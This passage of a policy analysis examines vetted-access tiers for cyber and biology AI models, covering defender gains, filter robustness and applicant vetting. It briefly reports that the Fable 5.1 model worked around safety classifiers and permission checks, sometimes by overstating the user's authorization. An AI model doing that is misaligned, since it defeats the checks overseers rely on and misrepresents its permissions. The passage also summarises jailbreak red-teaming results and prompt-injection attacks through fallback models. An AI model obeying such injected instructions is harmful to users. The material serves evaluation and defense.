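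The November numbers also indicate that the cybersecurity filter interrupts people most. If cybersecurity and biology blocks were the only two kinds, cutting them by 60 and 40 percent respectively would give the overall cut of 55 percent only if about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. The true share is probably a little different, since Fable has other filters.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude, partly because of the blocks. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to narrow their filters, especially where the most customers complain. This may help explain why people with everyday medical questions got relief from the blocks in August, while virologists, a much smaller group, had to wait for a vetting program.

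### What vetted defenders gained

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the best-documented case of a defender using these models. It began with Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary model open to the public. The Firefox crashes in Anthropic's exploit test came from that model, and Mozilla has since patched the flaws behind them.

Mythos Preview then found more than 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to a Mozilla count reported in Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. In November, Help Net Security quoted Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that flaws had become rarer and harder to spot with every new Claude model Mozilla used. He said Mythos 5.2 still did about twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of discovery. He did not define the measures, and the two scans were run at different times, so the doubling is more an expert's impression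 than a controlled result. Mozilla also works closely with Anthropic. Still, finding more flaws in code that earlier models had already searched is good evidence that the model improved.

It is harder to judge how much of this required vetted access. Unlike the public, Mythos users have both a stronger model than Opus and permission to use it on risky work. Writing exploits in June required both. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 40 percent on ExploitBench even with all its filters removed, and Fable 5 users had the stronger model but not the permission.

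For finding flaws, the stronger model matters less than the Mythos name suggests. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again. The results appear on Anthropic's product page:

| Model, without public filters | Vulnerabilities rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.3% |

Mythos 5.2 found about 150 more of the flaws than Opus 5.5. Neither model had its safeguards on, so the difference comes from the models themselves. But Opus 5.5 found more than Mythos 5.1, which had been the restricted model until that week. A security team with permission to use Opus 5.5 without safeguards would therefore have found more flaws than a team using Mythos 5.1 in September.

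Anthropic says in a footnote that Mythos 5.2 finds flaws about as well as Opus 5.5 on the company's other evaluations, as Mediasat noted. The test Anthropic featured is therefore the one on which Mythos did best. That test also uses flaws that were already public, and a model may have seen some of them in training.

Anthropic also relayed a result from a security firm it did not name. Of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found for the firm, one in six had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. For a company that defends a widely used product, finding those extra bugs may justify applying for access, because an attacker needs only one. A small firm that has never scanned its code would get most of the benefit from any good model it is allowed to use.

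Fable users can already search source code, so they should get part of this gain. But Anthropic gives no CVE Rediscovery score for Fable 5.2, explaining that it lists Mythos's score where Fable's safeguards intervene. The public filters would evidently interrupt some of the work in the test.

### What vetted biologists gained

Anthropic's protein-design trials more cleanly separate the effect of the model from the effect of lifting its filters. The task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target. Designing a new binder has usually taken a specialist weeks or months.

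In the first trial, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 each received a long set of instructions, access to specialized design software and a large amount of computing power. People approved technical requests but gave no scientific advice. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested them in a laboratory. The models produced 354 working binders from 1,320 designs and succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic compares the share of designs that worked with a typical 10 to 15 percent:

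| Model and method | Designs that bound their target |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per 24-hour session | 35.1% |

Moving from Opus to Mythos added 4.1 points, while having Mythos work on one target at a time added 8.4. The second comparison is inexact because the single-target sessions could use three times as much computing power in total and included two targets that the combined sessions left out. Even so, how the researchers organized the work seems to have mattered at least as much as which model they used.

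Opus even designed working binders for one of the hardest targets, TNFα, an inflammation signal that the drug Humira blocks. Mythos Preview failed to do so, and Anthropic does not know why.

In June, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.8 to the public, and the company's older models blocked only a narrow set of biology questions. If their filters allowed protein design, a laboratory with enough computing power could have got most of the improvement over the typical rate without vetting. A protein designer whom Fable turned away that month would then have lost less than the phrase "almost all biology queries blocked" suggests.

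Fable blocks protein design, so only vetted laboratories can use Mythos 5.1 for it. The loss to other users has probably grown since the first trial. According to Free Press Journal, outside laboratories confirmed that Mythos 5.1 reached a hit rate of nearly 50 percent across 12 targets. Part of the rise from 35 percent may come from a different choice of targets, since some proteins are much easier to bind than others. In the first trial, success rates ranged from zero on one target to 90 percent on another.

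On a later Anthropic test of binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, Opus 5.5 without safeguards 82.6 percent and Mythos 5.1 79.1 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored much higher here than its laboratory hit rate, so this test must measure something else or measure the hit rate under easier conditions. As in the test of finding software flaws, Opus 5.5 without safeguards beat the older Mythos 5.1 but trailed Mythos 5.2.

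For a laboratory, permission to use a model with its filters lifted matters more than whether that model is Opus or Mythos. Anthropic's vetting program for biologists is consistent with this, since it relaxes the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as on Mythos. Only a small group benefited at first, because Mythos 5.1 was initially open only to selected organizations in the United States.

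### People who use neither tier

Firefox users gain from Mozilla's work by installing an update, even if they have no Anthropic account and have never heard of Mythos. People who benefit indirectly like this are the largest group a vetted tier can help, so a count of vetted users understates the benefit.

Finding a flaw helps only once somebody confirms it, writes a patch and gets people to install it. Those steps were under strain before AI models were used to find flaws. Chris Boehm, the security executive who argued for wide access, told Help Net Security that the number of newly published vulnerabilities had risen from around 6,500 a year to over 48,000 in a decade. Better search tools add to the workload. An organization slow to install updates may even end up worse off, because a published patch can show attackers what it repairs.

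It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on any one company's vetted tier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found serious Firefox flaws this autumn that earlier AI testing had missed, so Firefox users would have seen some benefit even without Mythos. They probably benefited sooner because Anthropic let Mozilla start using Mythos in the spring.

Patients are further from any benefit. A binder is only the first step toward a drug, and small binders like these are not yet standard medicines. Anthropic says that much of the delay in drug development comes from policy and operations, which a better model does not remove. Another result may help gene therapy, though no patient has received a treatment based on it. According to Mediasat, Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the virus shells that carry gene therapies, and the method accurately modeled 28 of 34 shells.

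Other scientists have already benefited more modestly, because Anthropic published its prompts, its protein designs and the laboratory data from the first trial, including the failures. The published designs include 354 binders, a substantial addition to the about 770 that the two largest public collections had held between them. A biologist whom Fable refuses to help with molecular design can download those designs and work from them.

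## Whether the public filters stop misuse

Fable's filters stopped nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's published tests, but British government testers got partway past them within days. The evidence is much better for cybersecurity than for biology, and most of it comes from Anthropic or testers it hired.

### What a filter has to achieve

Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks. At the June launch, it said it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has one does not need a new trick for each step of a break-in.

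A simple calculation shows how cost and detection work together. Let *C* be the cost of finding a jailbreak and *n* the number of times an attacker can use it before the developer closes it. Let *v* be the value of each use, and *w* the value of what the attacker could get from other tools. The jailbreak pays if:

*n* × (*v* − *w*) > *C*

Suppose an expert spends five days and $10,000 on a jailbreak, and each use is worth $500 more than what other tools would provide. The expert must use it more than 20 times to make a profit. If the developer notices and blocks it after 10 uses, the expert loses $5,000. Filters raise the cost of developing a jailbreak, monitoring reduces the number of times it can be used, and better rival tools reduce the extra value of each use.

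But $10,000 may not deter a spy agency. And if someone publishes a jailbreak, *C* falls to almost nothing for everyone else until the developer blocks it. The share of attempts that a filter stops can therefore be misleading. A filter that stops 99,999 of 100,000 attempts has still failed if the remaining one is a universal jailbreak that spreads.

### Earlier filters and how they fared

Fable's classifiers build on *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic published in January 2025 that dealt mainly with questions about chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4 percent against a protected one. The protection increased computing use by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier, stricter prototype without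 finding a universal jailbreak, but one participant found one when Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for about a week in February.

A second paper, from January 2026, introduced the two-stage design that Fable uses. The design needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single-stage version and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

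Government testers have had more success at bypassing safeguards. Anthropic reported in 2025 that teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks of its safeguards, and that it used these findings to improve them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI has bypassed every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. This is progress, but several hours is still well short of the several days that Anthropic wants.

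### Attacks on Fable 5

Anthropic had several groups attack the filters before the June launch. Many of them worked on Opus 4.8 with very similar filters instead of on Fable itself. The table shows the main results Anthropic published.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
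| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one attack | A working Firefox exploit, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final cyber filters | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, and sometimes several steps of an attack |

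At the launch, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Those hours come from the public bounty, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8. The total is an estimate based on the number of attempts, and it works out to about 36 seconds per attempt. Many participants were probably making quick tries, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient expert could do.

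The private bounty tested Fable, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. If the submissions were independent, a success rate above about 0.15 percent would be unlikely. But they came from a limited group of people over a short time. Unlike real attackers, these people could not automate attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Anthropic's automated attacker could go back and try again. It completed 5 percent of its tasks with Fable, compared with 73 percent with Opus 4.7 and 57 percent with Opus 4.8, both under their normal safeguards. Some of the tasks were very simple, and Anthropic does not think the 5 percent indicates a serious weakness. However, the attacker was built on an older model, Opus 4.7, and a stronger attacker might do better.

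AISI's results are the most worrying. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack on its own, but not reliably complete a long one. They were still working on the method when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short test and advised against using the time taken to compare Fable with other models.

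Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful questions, and Fable answered none of the questions. AISI, however, got past the filters with a method made for the purpose. Fable therefore seems well protected against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but less so against specialists who develop new ones.

Research outside Anthropic found a similar pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from an Italian research laboratory, tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three judge models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. The study covers many kinds of harm, so it tests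 the models' trained refusals as well as the special filters for cybersecurity and biology.

The filters work very well when nobody is trying to evade them. They flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, though only after 27 turns on average. In a separate set of cyber tests, Anthropic made Fable stop, instead of handing over to Opus 4.8, when the filters triggered. Fable made no progress on the tasks.

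### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

AISI did not get to test version 5.1 before its September release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI's testers had got further with Fable 5 than any others. Later testing can still find problems, eWeek notes, but the developer can no longer fix them before launch.

Companies ran the published outside tests. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable had answered only requests its policy allows. In four of the 11, the testers got a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

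Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help, but this is a prediction rather than a test result. The difference matters because an attacker can use several models together. If Fable makes the weaker model's work faster or more reliable, it gives the attacker some uplift even when each of its answers looks harmless. Measuring that uplift would require giving the same testers the same tasks with the weaker model alone.

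10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which ran the bug bounties, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Anthropic's own automated attacker did about as well against 5.1 as against Fable 5.

If a malicious request gets past the filters, the model may still refuse it. With the filters off, version 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of the malicious requests in a test of coding tasks. These refusals would stop most plain requests that the filters miss. They would help less against a jailbreak, since an attacker who has found a way around the filters may also have found a way around the model's refusals.

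Filters can also fail because of what the model does. While monitoring its staff's use of its models, Anthropic caught cases in which the 5.1 model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Still, filters designed to stop people also have to withstand a capable model that tries to get past them.

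Results for 5.1 may not apply to 5.2. According to a review of 5.2's system card by the blogger thezvi, its cyber safeguards are similar to those on Opus 5.5. Anthropic says they are as robust as before despite blocking less than half as often, but outsiders would need to test 5.2 with new attacks to confirm this.

### When the fallback model is the weak point

The system card for 5.1 reports that, in some tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. These tests concern prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for an innocent user. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages. The tests don't measure whether a user can jailbreak Fable.

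In the hardest coding test, a Gray Swan attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 56.87 percent of them. The cyber filter sent about 64 percent of the requests to Opus 4.8, where close to nine in ten attacks succeeded. Fable answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

In the coding tests, attacks succeeded only on the fallback model, but this is not true in general. Anthropic found a weaker pattern in web browsing, where 21 of 29 successful attacks came in sessions that had fallen back to an older model, although only about 16 percent of sessions did so. By this count, an attack was about 14 times as likely to succeed after a fallback. In a broader set of prompt injection tests, Fable 5.1 and its fallback were about equally hard to attack, with success rates of 0.07 and 0.06 percent.

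The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between the models, because the requests that the filter sends to Opus 4.8 may be the scenarios that are easiest to attack. Even so, a filter that protects the public from malicious users can leave an innocent user more vulnerable to a malicious outsider. Suppose the engineer who maintains the file server asks Fable to review code that contains hidden instructions. If the filter wrongly flags her work as an attack, an older model takes over and is more likely to follow those instructions.

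Anthropic's prompt injection detectors reduced attacks' success rate in the hardest coding test from 56.87 to 12.80 percent. In the browsing test, the detectors and a check on the model's actions together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. Vetted users whose cyber filters are off should be able to avoid the fallbacks those filters trigger, a benefit of the vetted tier unrelated to hacking.

Fallback also has a smaller drawback for preventing misuse. Anthropic's automated audit rated Fable 5.1 with fallback slightly less well behaved than Mythos 5.1, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Those models are less capable, so their answers may also be less useful to an attacker.

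### The Amazon report

The jailbreak with the largest consequences came from Amazon, whose report led to the June suspension of both tiers. Amazon has a stake in the matter because it has invested in Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud service, and develops its own models. Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

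Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, made the finding sound less serious. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It called the flaws minor and previously known, and did not mention the exploit code. At that point, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, though the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

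Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the one exploit. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had only reached the safety margin.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the report did not show Fable giving attackers anything new. But the method still got past the filters, and the tests do not fully rule out that it might have worked on harder flaws. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but outsiders cannot check this without the report, and the company had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale.

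The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 blocked attempts should be easy to notice in the logs. The fix covers only one technique, and it increased false positives.

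Anthropic also reported that researchers from CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is better placed than most to judge, because it had found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's earlier filters. But Poireault's trade press report also attributed the verdict to Anthropic. Without CAISI's own account of how long it tested and what it tried, the verdict is weaker evidence than AISI's findings, which AISI worded itself.

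By September, Anthropic was allowing much of what had caused alarm in June. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws. In Gray Swan's tests, it sometimes also wrote inputs that demonstrated a flaw, which Anthropic says its policy permits. Full exploits remain off limits. The published evidence suggests that the June order treated a routine capability as dangerous, though Anthropic may instead have since accepted a risk that the government would not.

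### A scale for jailbreaks

Nobody had an agreed way to say how serious the Amazon finding was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
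| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor may raise the final level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a quick fix, or a jailbreak that has revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

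A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of the other axes, even if it is public, easy to use and effective on many targets. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the logging flaw described earlier. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021 would get a more serious rating, because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, even with the same model output, because other tools can now find the flaw.

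The level can also rise without any change to the model. AISI's June jailbreak would have scored low on discoverability while the institute kept it secret, but the score would have jumped the day someone leaked it. The fastest way to lower the risk from a secret jailbreak is therefore to fix it before it spreads. Anthropic has set up a reporting program and a team that watches for submissions around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

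On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so it would rate CJS-0. Under the scale, the government then should not have acted. This is a reason to be cautious about who does the scoring, because Anthropic and its partners sell AI models and benefit from a standard under which few findings justify a recall. Claims that use the scale can also sound precise but leave some possibilities open. For example, when Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, it did not rule out one at the High level.

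### How other models change the risk

If severity depends on what attackers can already do, the risk from Fable depends partly on models that Anthropic does not control. In June, someone who fully broke Fable's filters would have gained a great deal over what other models offered. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 221 of 250 trials on the Firefox test, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. AISI also found that Mythos 5 did better on expert cyber tasks than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested. It judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly secured company networks once it was inside them.

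By September, the newest Mythos model led the public Opus 5 by less than two to one on the same test, down from about ten to one in June, even though Mythos had also improved. These figures measure what the models can do, but an attacker would still have had to get past Opus 5's filters to use that ability.

The value of Fable's filters also depends on whether competing models are hosted or open-weight. If a rival's hosted model has weak filters, the rival can strengthen them or withdraw the model, which makes a jailbreak of Fable more valuable again, but an open-weight model stays available permanently. Once a model that anyone can download matches Fable at writing exploits, Fable's cyber filters will prevent little harm while still blocking defenders. Until then, each month the filters hold gives maintainers time to patch their software.

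Developers could also use this reasoning to excuse weak safeguards. If each developer compares its model with the least protected rival, one careless release lowers the standard for all, and each can say that its own model added nothing. A second source can still help attackers if it is cheaper, faster or more reliable than the first. A developer that relies on the comparison should therefore test whether attackers can get the same result elsewhere with the same effort, as Anthropic did in part when it gave Amazon's tasks to eight other models.

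The comparison is less reassuring for biology. A software maker can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, but protecting people against a new virus takes longer. Biology filters are also harder to test fully, because a tester who gets an answer about a dangerous pathogen cannot safely try it to see whether it works. Anthropic has published far more attacks on Fable's cyber filters than on its biology filters, so the cyber tests do not justify the same confidence in the biology filters, where a single failure could do the most damage.

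## Whether vetting admits the right people

The safety of a vetted tier depends on who ends up using it. Developers can check who applicants are, where they work and how they protect their accounts, but they cannot know what applicants will do later. Vetting also covers only people who apply, and the outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had not applied.

### What a check can establish

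If a penetration tester wants Mythos to write exploits, her identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to have a physical government ID and a phone in case they are asked for a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks make it hard to invent a security firm, though a patient criminal could still register a real one.

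An applicant's purpose is harder to check. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work, and in-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Past reports and professional certificates can show that an applicant has done honest work before. The teams' confirmation is only a promise where it covers tests that nobody has planned yet.

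Developers can enforce some account security themselves. Anthropic's software keeps a project inactive until its login settings meet the program's rules. For other measures, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, Anthropic accepts the organization's attestation.

OpenAI requires individual members to register at least one physical security key with credentials that can't be copied to another device. Members can also keep other passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device or in a password manager. A stolen password alone should be of little use. But these measures protect only the login, so malware on a computer that is already logged in might still reach the model.

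An insider with a real passport, a real job and a clean record can pass all of these checks and still sell an exploit. The risk grows with the number of people an organization gives access to. Anthropic's limits for its two most permissive levels of cyber access are 25 and 75 users per organization. If one approved user in a thousand misused access each year, and users acted independently, the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be about 2.5 percent for an organization with 25 users and about 7 percent for one with 75.

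### How Anthropic admits users

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first partners itself. Inviting well-known organizations avoids fake applicants, but a good security firm that Anthropic overlooks gets no chance to make its case.

The expanded Cyber Verification Program takes applications for three levels of access:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
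|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on power grids, flight systems or payments between banks | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

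For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one recognized proof of its expertise, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalog of software flaws. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, has done recent client work and has public information about its services. Anthropic says that meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

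Applicants who qualify only for a lower level of access get that level while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the program's rules describe no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave several reasons for refusing an organization, including that its main business isn't defensive or that Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organization to hand over access, and it is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These last two concerns apply even to honest firms, which can come under pressure or pass their work to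 a customer who misuses it.

Anthropic has explained less about how it vets biologists. Its product page says that life scientists can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but not what evidence they need, how they might lose access or whether they can appeal. This summer, Anthropic also offered grants for research on rare diseases and said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

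### How OpenAI admits users

An individual applying for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a suitable security key before starting the identity check. OpenAI turns down anyone under 18. If the check fails, the system may offer another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override or explain the result.

An automated check can treat applicants the same whether or not they have friends at the company. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's earlier research programs lacked this equal treatment. But an automated check's mistakes are hard to correct. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an applicant reported passing the ID check but still being ineligible, and said support had no way to find out why. The applicant also reported getting into Anthropic's program instantly. This is a single unverified account, but it fits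 OpenAI's description of what its support staff can do.

OpenAI has also admitted to a larger mistake, a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and apologized. These users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI does not say whether the fault let in people who should have failed. A user who lost access in August wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that it disappeared without warning after more than a month. A security team could lose its tools the same way in the middle of an investigation.

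Organizations also sign a contract. OpenAI's terms require them to guarantee that their application is accurate, not share logins, and report any suspected unauthorized use immediately. If someone uses their logins in breach of the terms, they must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. This liability gives a large company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it is less likely to deter a criminal and may put off a small honest firm that could not survive such a claim. OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

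The table compares the procedures for security users.

| Procedure | Who decides | What applicants must show | How access can end | What a refused applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | At first nothing, because Anthropic chose the partners | Anthropic cut off every partner in June 2026 to comply with a government order | At first nothing, because there was no open application |
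| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | Identity, type of work and account security; evidence of expertise for the higher levels | Anthropic withdraws it at its discretion | Reapply after seven days |
| Daybreak for individuals | OpenAI, partly through an automated check | Identity, age, a paid plan and a security key | The user's plan or security settings no longer qualify, or OpenAI withdraws it | Try again if the system allows it |
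| Daybreak for organizations | OpenAI | Security capabilities, intended work and signed attestations | OpenAI suspends it at its discretion, without a refund | The contract describes no appeal |

### The group that got into Mythos Preview

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized users had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web relayed that the members met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they gathered information about unreleased AI models.

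Two things made this possible, according to Fortune's (2026) account of Bloomberg's report. One member of the group worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic and already had some access through that job. The group then guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's past naming habits, which it knew from information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

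The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, which is strong evidence that it had access. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but this is harder to establish because a demonstration cannot show everything the members did in two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

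The group never applied to Glasswing, so Anthropic had not misjudged an applicant. The group got in through a vendor that had its own access. Its members apparently needed little more than the contractor's access and the right address, so the vendor's systems may not have checked whether each person had permission to use this particular model. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Either Anthropic's monitoring had missed two weeks of regular use, or the company had noticed and not yet managed to stop it.

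Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group of intruders got Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks.

Since then, both companies have made stolen or shared access harder to use. Anthropic requires organizations at its two higher levels to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI limits network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber by default. But these rules apply to customers, so to prevent another case like the one in April, Anthropic would have to enforce similar rules on its own contractors.

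### Misuse by admitted users

The April incident provides little evidence of how often vetted customers misuse their access. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* mentions that OpenAI has seen more attempts at misuse, including by malicious hackers and by groups trying to distill its models, but does not say whether any of those responsible had passed vetting. The companies' program rules don't state how many members were removed for misuse, so outsiders cannot calculate a misuse rate from them.

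Even if a developer finds no misuse among vetted users, the misuse rate could still be too high. Suppose 200 organizations use a vetted model for six months, a total of 100 years of use, and the developer finds no misuse. If 3 percent of organizations misused the model each year, the chance of a clean record would be about 5 percent. The record therefore makes rates much above 3 percent unlikely, but it can't rule out a rate of 1 or 2 percent. In the invented example that compared the two tiers earlier, a vetted account stopped being worthwhile at 1 percent.

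That calculation assumes the developer notices every case. If it notices only half, the same record is compatible with a rate of about 6 percent. Some cases would be very hard to notice. An employee can ask for an exploit for an authorized test and sell a copy later, and the developer would see an ordinary request from an approved user.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get only the lowest level of vetted access from either company. Anthropic's Defense Access suits a volunteer open-source maintainer who needs to confirm a flaw. It does not include developing exploits, which a researcher may need in order to convince a software company that a flaw is serious. The strongest reason to exclude individuals from that work is that no employer supervises them. But some of the best people at finding flaws work alone, and a rule against individuals excludes them regardless of their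 record.

Some admitted researchers also complain that Daybreak Blue is too restrictive, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. They say it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Small firms can sometimes qualify for the higher levels, but they have more trouble producing the evidence. A one-person testing company could qualify for Red Team Access if it was recently credited with finding a flaw. Without that or another recognized proof, it doesn't qualify because it has fewer than the required two certified testers, and a firm in its first year fails however skilled its staff are. Small companies also have less control over who uses the access. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user, including staff who do no security work, while larger customers can restrict it to particular groups.

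OpenAI says it also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This criterion favors companies whose products protect many others, which was Anthropic's reason for starting with a small group. The criterion fits less well with OpenAI's argument in April that nobody should pick winners and losers.

Applicants can be refused because of their location, however well qualified they are. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions without it. One reason to exclude a country is that identity documents there may be hard to check, and another is that its government may be able to seize a customer's account. But a hospital in an excluded country faces many of the same criminals as a hospital in Ohio, and its staff cannot get access by sending better evidence.

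### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its most permissive level of cyber access, with the US government, which is one reason these reviews take longest. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Glasswing members move to this level without new approval for current models.

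The government may know things Anthropic cannot find out, such as whether a foreign intelligence service secretly controls an applicant. But a foreign organization, such as a European grid operator, might not want American officials to learn which of its own systems it plans to attack in a test. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. The program's rules don't specify what standards the government applies or whether it can veto an applicant.

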